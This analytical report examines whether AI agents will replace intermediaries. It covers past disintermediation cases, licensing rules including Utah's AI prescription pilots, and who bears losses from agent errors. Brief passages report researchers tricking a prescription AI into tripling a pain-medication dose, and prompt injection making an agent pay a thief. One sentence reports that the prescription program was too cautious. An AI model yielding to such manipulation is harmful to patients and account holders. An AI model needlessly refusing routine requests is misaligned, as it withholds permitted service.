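Zillow and similar sites let house buyers search for themselves, much as Expedia did for travellers, but estate agents kept their customers. The latest survey by the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, found that 90% of buyers and a record 92% of sellers used an agent in the year to June 2026 (Once, 2026, *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record*). Florida Realtors (2025) noted that the share of sales made without an agent had fallen gradually over four decades to 5%.

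*Commissions and Omissions*, by the Federal Reserve economists Banerjee and Paciorek (2025), examined more than 45 million home listings. The average commission sellers offered buyers' agents fell only from about 3% in the late 1990s to about 2.7% in 2023. Rising house prices could explain more than half of that decline, since an agent may accept a lower rate on a more expensive house.

After inflation, house prices almost doubled over the period, so the commission on a typical sale grew by roughly three-quarters, even though buyers could now do much of the searching. Individual agents did not necessarily get richer. Banerjee and Paciorek cite earlier research that found higher house prices attract more agents, each of whom then sells fewer houses.

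They also cite evidence that houses listed with low commissions take longer to sell and are less likely to sell at all, and that cut-price brokerages struggle to get cooperation from agents at larger firms. A seller who cuts the buyer's agent's commission from 3% to 2% on a $400,000 house saves $4,000, but loses that saving if the house sells for 1% less.

A legal settlement has since changed who pays. From August 2024, agents could no longer advertise the buyer's agent's commission in the shared listing databases, and buyers had to agree in writing what their own agent would earn. In a survey by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), 53% of housing counsellors said that sellers now covered this fee "never", "rarely" or only "sometimes", but 66% said that their clients negotiated fees that infrequently. According to the brokerage Redfin (2025), the average buyer's agent commission fell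 to 2.36% just as the rules took effect. *Average Buyer's Agent Commission Up Slightly Since New NAR Rules* (WRE News, 2025) reported an average of 2.42% a year later, about the same as when the settlement was announced. Such customs may take years to weaken, but Citrini's scenario requires the commission to fall below 1% by March 2027.

### The cost of finance as a whole

A saving on one service can reappear as a fee on another, so the economist Thomas Philippon measured US finance as a whole. He divided what the industry earns each year, in wages and profits, by the value of the loans, shares, deposits and other assets it handles for households and companies:

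*unit cost = income of the finance industry / intermediated assets*

In *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2015) estimated that savers earned 1.5–2 percentage points a year less than borrowers paid. He found no lasting fall in this unit cost over 130 years, from the age of the telegraph to the age of the web. In a 2012 draft, he had concluded that it rose over the previous 30 years.

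Philippon later revised this, writing in *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (2019) that the cost had begun to decline in the previous five years. In the abstract of another version, he credited technology and competition. The evidence for a decline is thin, because the 2019 paper's charts stop in 2015. He still found no significant long-run fall after adjusting for changes in the mix of borrowers.

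Trading commissions disappeared while finance as a whole went on costing as much as ever, because people traded more when trading was cheap and because many financial fees are a percentage of assets. When share prices double, these fees double too, although the work does not. Estate agents came to earn more per sale in the same way, as house prices rose.

Cheaper technology also brings intermediaries new customers. In Philippon's model, people hire an adviser only if the gain on their savings exceeds the fixed cost of serving them. If advice adds 1% a year after other fees and each client costs $500 a year to serve, only people with more than $50,000 in savings will hire an adviser. If software cuts the cost per client to $20 a year, anyone with more than $2,000 will.

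The unit cost does not measure improvements in service very well. Philippon cites one study in which online mortgage lenders processed applications 20% faster than traditional ones, and another in which they charged 0.14–0.16 percentage points more interest. Some borrowers were apparently paying for speed. Still, his results are a reason not to forecast that AI agents will reduce total spending on intermediaries just because they make particular services cheaper.

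### Which features separate the cases

The table compares all seven cases. Under "Must others change?", it shows whether a customer could switch alone or other firms had to adopt the technology at the same time.

| Intermediary and technology | Lost business? | Standard product? | Stake | Reversible? | Licence? | Who paid? | Must others change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents, online booking | Yes | Yes | Hundreds of dollars | Partly, for a fee | Rarely | Airline | No |
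| Full-service stockbrokers, online trading | Yes | Yes | Often thousands | Partly, at a new price | Yes | Investor | No |
| Newspapers, online classifieds | Yes | Yes | Price of an advertisement | Yes | No | Advertiser | No |
| Banks and clearing houses, blockchain | Mostly no | Yes | Up to billions | Hardly | Yes | Their customers and members | Yes |
| Doctors, expert systems | No | No | Health or life | Often not | Yes | Mostly insurers | Partly |
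| Financial advisers, robo-advisers | No | Portfolio yes, guidance no | Life savings | Partly | Yes | Client | No |
| Estate agents, online listings | No | No | Largest purchase of most lives | Hardly | Yes | Seller, until recently | Yes |

No single feature separates the two groups. All four survivors needed a licence, but so did the stockbrokers. Stakes were mostly lower where intermediaries lost business, though an investor could put a year's salary into one trade. There is no clear pattern in who paid, and the housing settlement suggests that changing who pays does little by itself, at least within a year. The number of payers may matter more. A handful of airlines could cut every travel agent's commission within weeks, while millions of home sellers each have to negotiate separately.

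The intermediaries that lost business differed from the others in that they sold a standard product and their customers could also switch without waiting for anyone else. A seat on the nine o'clock flight to Denver, for example, is the same whoever sells it. Clearing houses also handled a standard product, but everyone connected to them would have had to switch at the same time. Houses and illnesses vary from case to case, so the intermediaries that deal with them had no standard product to sell.

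Financial advisers fit this rule only if their product is guidance. If their product is the portfolio, the rule implies that they should have lost their clients. It's easy to choose the definition that fits the rule after seeing the result.

The rule is weak evidence even without that problem. If coin tosses had decided all 42 entries for the seven cases and six features, some pair of features would still separate the cases this neatly about one time in five. The cases are also not independent, since most of them depend on the same internet in the same country. The features overlap too, because small purchases tend to be both standardised and easy to reverse. The pattern justifies only a small adjustment to a forecast.

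### The prediction that high-stakes markets come first

Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in high-stakes markets such as housing and investment. If that means replacing human intermediaries, the older cases suggest the opposite order. Estate agents and financial advisers stayed in business, while people booking flights and selling sofas stopped using intermediaries or switched to cheaper ones.

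Investment, however, shows both outcomes, because software took over placing trades but not deciding what to own. An order for $50,000 of shares takes the same few clicks as one for $500, so the amount of money at stake may matter less than whether customers can say exactly what they want.

Shahidi and colleagues could reply that older software needed standard products because it could compare only fixed details, such as prices, dates and numbers of bedrooms. An AI agent can read an inspection report and ask the seller about a damp basement. If they are right, the pattern in the table results from the limits of older software and is weak evidence about the future of housing.

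Customers can also save more by replacing an expensive service. Michigan Public (2025) described a buyer of a $10.2 million house who used ShopProp, a flat-fee brokerage. An ordinary agent might have kept $255,000, but the buyer paid $7,995 and got $247,000 back. On a $400,000 house, the same flat fee would save only about $2,000 compared with a 2.5% commission. An AI service that charged $500 would save $9,500, more than anyone could save by delegating grocery shopping.

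This answers the point about standardisation well, but it doesn't address the need for others to cooperate. A buyer with an AI agent still needs the seller's agent to show the home and take the offer seriously. Large savings have not been enough so far either. ShopProp's business has grown by about 26% a year, yet average commissions have hardly changed.

The prediction seems more plausible if it includes AI that only assists intermediaries. *AI, New Tech Resetting the Client Experience for the Better* (Catarevas, 2026) reports that estate agents increasingly use AI for mundane tasks so that they can spend more time with clients. AI is probably more likely to replace intermediaries in small, standard purchases.

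### Losing margin without losing customers

An intermediary can keep its customers and still lose most of what it earns from them. Brokers kept many customers but had to find another way to charge them. Travel agents lost both customers and commissions, while estate agents have so far lost little of either.

The consultant Kapron, in *Forget disintermediation. Agentic commerce destroys banking pricing power*, expects AI agents to reduce what banks and card networks earn per payment. US shops pay an average of about 1.81% of each purchase to the bank that issued the customer's card. Kapron argues that this fee depends partly on people using the same card every time out of habit. An agent without that habit could choose a cheaper method, such as a stablecoin or a direct transfer between bank accounts. Visa and Mastercard would remain involved because they are building the systems that identify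 agents and limit their spending. Small banks would be the most exposed, as few could afford to build such systems themselves.

Kapron offers no evidence that agents have begun switching payment methods, and does not consider who pays the card fee. The shop pays it, and the cardholder often gets some of it back in rewards, so an agent working for the cardholder has a reason to keep using the card. If the card pays 1.5% back, a shop that would save $1.81 on a $100 purchase by avoiding the card would have to offer a discount of more than $1.50 to change the agent's choice, and would keep less than 31 cents. In countries such as Brazil and India, where instant bank transfers are already cheap and popular, an agent may not need a card.

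## Judging whether regulation will hold AI agents back

Stockbrokers' licences did not protect their commissions, because a discount broker could get the same licence and charge less. A doctor's licence gives more protection, since no company can normally obtain one for a program, however well it prescribes. A forecaster who knows only that a profession needs a licence therefore knows little about its prospects. Three questions about the particular act help more:

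1. Does the law reserve the act to a licensed person?
2. May a licensed firm perform it through software?
3. Who can grant an exception?

These questions concern who may act. Other rules, such as an adviser's duty to learn a client's circumstances, govern how well someone must act. The distinction matters to anyone who expects AI to keep improving, because improvement helps a program meet a standard of quality but does not make it a licensed person. However, a legislature can change a licensing rule in one vote, while good evidence that a program is safe may take years to collect.

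| Act | Reserved to a licensed person? | May a firm use software? | Who can grant an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a drug in the US | Yes | Rarely, as in Utah's pilots | States, but Congress for federal law |
| Advising someone on their legal case in the US | In most states | Under a lawyer's supervision | State supreme courts and legislatures |
| Pursuing a client's debt through an English court | Yes | Yes, if the regulator authorises the firm | Software needs none |
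| Managing a client's investments in the US | No, but the firm must register | Yes | Software needs none |

### Utah's prescription pilots

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy that can set aside a state rule for one company's product. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating the profession must also sign, and that an exception lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. Under one of these exceptions, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026:

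1. The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses a medicine from a list of about 190 and pays $4.
2. The program verifies her identity and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database.
3. It asks about her medical history, side effects, allergies and other medicines.
4. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor.

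The program cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Doctors approve the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before a pharmacy receives them. They check the next 1,000 after the pharmacy receives them, and then only a random sample.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused, because doctors were still approving every renewal, and pointed out that the board is only advisory. The board's head, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

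The doctors had no veto, but the pilot became stricter. The state removed two drugs from the list, and it now applies the 250-renewal threshold to each group of medicines rather than to all of them combined. A working group of the medical board also meets regularly with the AI office to discuss new proposals.

So far the pilot has taken almost no business from Utah's doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports figures that investigative journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Even if every request had brought in $4, Doctronic would have earned about $9,300.

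Regulation is only part of the reason. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, told Perrone that the program was too cautious and often sent uncontroversial requests to doctors. The review rules will also slow its progress. If only renewals that the AI completed count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it by the end of September.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah officials prepared for the medical board, adds that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Nonalgorithmic reports that both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. An error rate can't be calculated from this without knowing how many renewals the doctors reviewed.

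Some errors may also go undetected despite high agreement. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the program has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. If the reviewing doctors do not see the test results either, they could agree with the program and both be wrong.

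Security researchers found a different weakness when they tricked the system behind the service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy replied in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

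### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. Nolla Health's program examines photographs of a patient's face, asks questions and prescribes a cream or gel for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The program can prescribe only treatments the state has approved in advance, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne.

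ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the program issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, a doctor reviews only a sample each week. The Utah office's own description of such pilots is stricter at first, with two doctors approving each early prescription, but looser later, with weekly and eventually monthly reviews. The office also requires the program to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before supervision is first loosened. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations.

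A licensed doctor remains the official prescriber in all of Utah's prescribing pilots, even for prescriptions that no doctor reads before they go out. So a forecast that AI would prescribe "without a doctor" has not come true there, but a forecast that it would prescribe without a doctor's prior approval could come true on a small scale. Removing prior approval could still leave doctors with less work. Doctronic's co-founder told Perrone that he wants each doctor to manage thousands more patients.

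Other states may follow. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license medical AI services. Utah's officials have about 40 more pilot proposals to evaluate. They are considering several permanent systems, including one in which an AI would train, complete a "digital residency" and hold something like a doctor's licence. Their slides list "disintermediation of trusted providers" among the risks.

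### The federal line between advice and decisions

Utah can waive only its own rules. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's program is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. A program may now recommend a single drug to a doctor if only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have some freedom to decide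 what it means.

The FDA still oversees software that replaces clinical judgement or influences urgent care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). MYCIN, for example, could show a doctor the reasons for its advice, but it might still need approval today because it advised on meningitis, which is an emergency.

An exemption for advice to clinicians does not easily cover a program that renews a prescription by itself. Doctronic argues that it is practising medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether it had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it will mostly leave such services alone. Federal law is therefore a weak barrier for now, but a new administration could enforce it without new legislation.

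Approval is also possible. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its clinical AI, although an FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

Congress could also decide whether an AI counts as a prescriber. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in January 2025, would let an AI prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA approved it. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act is broader and would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

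### Legal advice

Most US states forbid anyone without a licence from practising law, which usually includes advising people on their own cases and drafting documents for them. In 1999 a federal court in Texas applied this rule to Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and contracts, and banned its sale in the state. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly warned users it was not a substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

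A technology company cannot easily avoid the problem by opening a law firm, because most states do not let non-lawyers own one, though Arizona has since 2021. State supreme courts usually control these rules, so an AI company seeking an exception often has to persuade judges, who are themselves lawyers.

Lawsuits have so far done little to stop AI companies. The law firm MillerKing sued DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm had not shown that it was harmed. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, had more success with a rule about quality. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a lawyer, and in 2025 the company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that it did unless it had evidence.

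A more important case began in March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Chicago. A woman who had settled a disability claim with Nippon used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and the insurer had to respond to dozens of court filings. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, which OpenAI denies. If Nippon wins, AI companies may have to restrict what chatbots tell people who represent themselves, even when those people want the help.

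England reserves less legal work for lawyers. Anyone there may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for a client. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm charges £2 for a polite reminder letter. The client must approve each step, and the system may not suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent it. Named solicitors remain responsible. The founders planned to check every document at first and only a sample later, much as Utah does with prescriptions.

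Garfield.Law shows that a regulator can authorise an AI service without changing who may conduct litigation. It is weaker evidence that solicitors will lose work, because few businesses would pay a solicitor hundreds of pounds to recover a small debt. Like robo-advisers, the firm may mostly serve people who would otherwise have had no professional help.

### Investment advice

An AI company can enter investment advice more easily. It can register as an adviser with the SEC under the 1940 law that let robo-advisers open early. The SEC normally has 45 days to accept the application or begin proceedings to refuse it. Smaller advisers usually register with a state instead.

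The company then has to meet rules about quality, which require it to learn enough about a client to give suitable advice, act in the client's best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest. If its agent recommends holding cash at a bank that pays the company a commission, the company has to tell the client about the commission. These duties add costs, but they apply to human advisers too. In 2025 the SEC also withdrew a proposal for stricter rules on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour.

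It is less clear whether a general chatbot needs to register. The 1940 law covers businesses that advise people about securities for pay, but in 1985 the Supreme Court held that a newsletter offering the same advice to every reader did not need to register. Unlike the newsletter, a chatbot that tells Maya to sell half her shares is giving personal advice. But her subscription also pays for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so the company can argue that it is not in the business of investment advice.

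If the agent also places Maya's order, a registered broker still has to execute it. The rules therefore keep an intermediary in the transaction, but they do little to protect human advisers from a registered company that uses AI.

### Bans and postponed duties

Some states are becoming stricter. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making treatment decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada had passed a similar law earlier that year. But the Illinois ban does not cover self-help material that is not presented as therapy, so people can probably still discuss their depression with a general chatbot. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits how they use personal information.

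The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates quality. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether someone can repay a loan and setting prices for life and health insurance. Companies will have to manage the risks of these systems, keep records and let people oversee them. The list does not include ordinary investment advice or legal advice to consumers.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A forecast that ends before December 2027 should therefore give the high-risk duties little weight, although some companies will prepare early. The Act also leaves in place national rules on who may prescribe drugs or represent clients.

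### Will the professions keep their monopoly?

One reading of this evidence is that licensed professions will succeed in defending their monopolies. They are well organised, and legislators could act after an AI's mistake harms a single patient. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model legislation would license medical AI, told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from health workers' fears for their incomes. Smith objected on medical grounds, because Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. Both motives can be real, and both lead doctors to resist.

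Alternatively, the monopoly may cover less than it seems. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA's new guidance largely does not address consumer chatbots. The law restricts formal acts, such as signing a prescription or representing someone in court, but people can get much of the advice freely.

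But a profession that controls a formal act, such as prescribing, can also charge for the advice that comes with it. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a patient which acne cream she needs. If only a doctor can prescribe it, she may still have to pay $150 for an appointment that tells her nothing new. Utah's pilot programs threaten that income because they offer prescriptions without an appointment.

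This suggests that licensing protects doctors more than lawyers or financial advisers. Patients cannot write their own prescriptions, but people can represent themselves in court and investors can place their own orders. Good advice from a chatbot can therefore completely replace a lawyer or financial adviser for these people, even if no regulator grants an exception. The argument is weaker for complicated lawsuits, where someone who represents herself may lose because she cannot question a witness well.

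The table gives the present effect of regulation on five acts in the US, and events that would change it.

| Act | Effect now | Event to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing with no doctor responsible | Stops it | A state licenses an AI prescriber, and federal law accepts it |
| Prescribing while a doctor checks only a sample | Stops it in most places and slows it in Utah | Utah makes its exceptions permanent, or the FDA halts a pilot |
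| Representing a client in court | Stops it | A state supreme court lets an AI do so |
| Helping people represent themselves | Little so far | A court finds an AI company liable for unauthorised practice |
| Managing investments | Adds duties and some cost | The SEC requires general chatbots to register |

These events differ in how much they should change a forecast. Another pilot would add little, because a state can approve one that hardly anyone uses. A permanent law would matter more, especially in a large state such as Texas. For prescriptions, the most useful figure would be the number an AI issues each month without a doctor reading them first.

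## Judging who will pay when an AI agent errs

If an English solicitor carelessly sends a house buyer's deposit to the wrong account, the buyer can usually recover the money. Solicitors owe their clients a duty to work with reasonable skill and care, and a client who loses money because a solicitor breached that duty can sue. Every law firm regulated by the Solicitors Regulation Authority must also carry at least £2 million of insurance, so an insurer can pay the claim even if the firm cannot.

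Clients have limited recourse against human intermediaries. The client has to prove carelessness, so an adviser whose recommended shares fall in value usually owes nothing. Many American home inspectors have clients sign a contract that limits liability to the inspection fee, which might be $500 on a $400,000 house. Hardly anyone sues over a $200 loss. AI agents are therefore competing with intermediaries who offer valuable recourse for large, obvious blunders but weak recourse for most other errors.

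### One wrong booking

Suppose Lena asks an AI agent to book a refundable hotel room for the second weekend in May, costing no more than $200. The agent mistakenly pays $200 for a non-refundable room on the first weekend. The loss could fall on Lena, the hotel, the company that developed the agent, her bank, the card network or an insurer.

Lena probably has a binding contract with the hotel. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person is aware of it. Section 10 lets people cancel some mistakes they make while using a seller's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. Lena didn't make that kind of mistake, because the error was her own agent's. She could still plead mistake under ordinary contract law, but that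 is difficult if the hotel had no reason to notice anything wrong.

The hotel would be in a worse position if its own software had misled her. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it would not help a customer whose own agent misread a correct web page.

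Lena could also turn to the developer, but its terms probably limit what it owes her. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid over the past year, whichever was greater. The security company PromptArmor quotes harsher terms from Docker, which makes tools for programmers. They disclaim liability for agents' actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable" and require customers to defend Docker against other people's claims.

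Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lena would still have to prove the rest of her case, and the defendant could still argue that someone else was at fault. US courts also often refuse damages for carelessness that caused only a financial loss. They leave such losses to be settled under the contract, which in Lena's case the developer wrote.

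The European Union's new Product Liability Directive appears more generous, but it excludes purely financial loss. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data. It could therefore cover the harm if a defective agent ordered a dangerous dose of medicine, but not the money lost if the agent booked a trip for the wrong weekend.

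### Refunds from the bank or card issuer

If Lena paid by debit card, her protection comes from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. When a thief uses a stolen card, the customer loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. After that, her limit rises to $500, and she can lose more if she ignores her statements for over 60 days.

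The limits apply only to unauthorised payments. If a customer gives someone her card, the bank may treat whatever that person buys as authorised, even if the person ignores her instructions, until she tells the bank otherwise. Backbase, which sells software to banks, gives the example of a man who lends a friend his card to buy a sandwich. If the friend buys a Tesla instead, the bank does not have to refund the man.

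No regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a friend. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent is not one, though the company running it is. A court could hold that Lena gave her card to that company, or that she made the payment herself using the agent as a tool, and she would bear the loss in either case.

Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm, is less sure and warns banks that they may be underwriting agents' mistakes without knowing it. It asks whether a customer whose agent buys 260 chicken nuggets has authorised the purchase. It adds that Regulation E requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. But a bank that sends a hotel the $200 an agent requested has arguably made no error.

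Lena's case would be stronger if a criminal had hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions to it on a web page (prompt injection). She would not have given the criminal her card, and Regulation E already treats a payment as unauthorised if a thief got the card or password from the customer by fraud. A court might extend that rule to a thief who deceives the customer's software.

A credit card would give her further rights. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50, and the card networks usually waive even that. She can also dispute a charge if the goods never arrived or were not what the merchant promised. In a chargeback, her bank takes the money back through the card network from the merchant's bank, which normally takes it from the merchant. But this hotel delivered what the agent ordered at the agreed price, so it would have a good defence.

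| What went wrong with the $200 | Who probably bears the loss in the US |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads the dates | Lena |
| The hotel's chatbot wrongly promises a refund | The hotel |
| The hotel charges twice | The hotel, once she disputes it |
| A thief steals her card number from the developer | The bank or the merchant that accepted the card |
| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled |
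| The agent pays again after she has told the bank to stop it | The bank |

### How the banks changed their terms

In the autumn of 2026, large American banks began to set their own rules. On 14 October, five weeks after the launch of Muse, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who was liable for payments that an AI authorised. It also wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

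New terms followed. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, gives the sequence:

- On 27 October, JPMorgan Chase barred third parties from logging in with customers' details. Customers who let an outside AI in anyway accept all the risks and losses. Bank of America warned its customers the same day not to give agents their login details.
- In mid-November, Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it. PNC changed its terms that week too, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.
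- On 24 November, Wells Fargo's new terms took effect.

Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes a stronger clause from the agreement itself, under which an agent's transactions count as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank does not monitor what agents do, and the customer bears the risk of manipulated inputs such as prompt injection.

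Customers must also withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so and produce it if the bank asks. They stay responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. Colliander also reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked about a customer who can prove that she ordered her agent to stop but whose agent carried on. Under Regulation E, telling the bank should be enough to protect her from later payments, even if she kept no evidence of what she told the agent.

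Much of this is older than the headlines implied. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all actions that people they had authorised took on an account, "including those you did not want or intend". In November the bank extended that rule to software. The rule suits people better than software, because a bookkeeper with access to the account can query an odd instruction, and the customer can sue or prosecute one who steals. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor whom Colliander quotes, observes that consumers approve goals rather than every click.

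Under federal law, the terms cannot waive the consumer rights that Regulation E protects. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both acknowledge this. Citi's clause on hacking may therefore be unenforceable against a consumer whose login details were stolen. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, so a small firm whose agent pays a fake $20,000 invoice has much less protection than Lena.

Courts may take years to clarify who pays when an agent errs. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer-protection law and lead to litigation. But Wells Fargo's customers agree to settle most disputes by private arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. Few will go through arbitration over $200, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent.

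Regulators could act sooner, and their attitude seems to be changing. According to Albu, they privately welcomed the banks' limits on agents in October, although officials thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. By 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) was reporting closer scrutiny of the liability terms. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether large banks were unfairly shifting these losses onto customers. An inquiry can easily end without a new rule, so it should change a forecast only slightly.

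Banks also have a reason unrelated to errors to discourage agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. An agent could move that money to an account that pays interest, and Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on it would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. Colliander notes that Citi's new terms do not apply to the bank's own agents. Even once the law is clear, banks probably won't welcome outside agents.

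The banks have a fair complaint about developers. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, argued that companies that make AI agents must take direct responsibility for payments that go wrong. A bank did not build Lena's agent and cannot test it, but the developer can fix the fault for every user at once.

### Proving what the user asked for

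A bank can see that Lena's agent spent $200 at a hotel, but not that she had asked for a different weekend. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes bankers discussing this gap at an industry conference in November. Without a record of her instructions, the bank cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or Lena changed her mind.

One solution already exists for regular payments. Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* describes electronic mandates in India, Hong Kong, Australia and Brazil that let a customer authorise a particular company to take payments up to a set amount and at a set frequency, and cancel the mandate in her banking app. Citi expects such records of authorisation to largely eliminate disputes over purchases that customers had authorised.

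That helps merchants, but Lena might gain little. If her mandate allowed up to $200 for hotels, the wrong booking was within it, and the record would help the hotel defeat her claim. The mandate limits how much the agent can waste, but to prove an error, the record would also have to include the dates and the word "refundable". Someone would also have to promise a refund when the booking did not match.

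Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* reports that American Express is extending purchase protection to transactions by AI agents. The company's system also records what the cardholder wants, her spending limit and her preferred merchants. American Express issues many of its own cards and runs the network, so it can set the fee, check the record and pay the refund without negotiating with another bank.

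### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance is becoming a less reliable source of compensation for AI errors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted much broader wording for some professional and management policies, to exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so they are better evidence of insurers' concerns than of how many businesses have lost cover.

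Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured against underperforming AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began covering companies against losses when AI tools such as chatbots perform badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

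Nearly all of this insurance protects businesses. It helps a customer only if the insured company owes her money. If a developer's terms exclude liability for wrong bookings, the developer may owe Lena nothing, in which case its insurance won't help her.

### Pricing the risk

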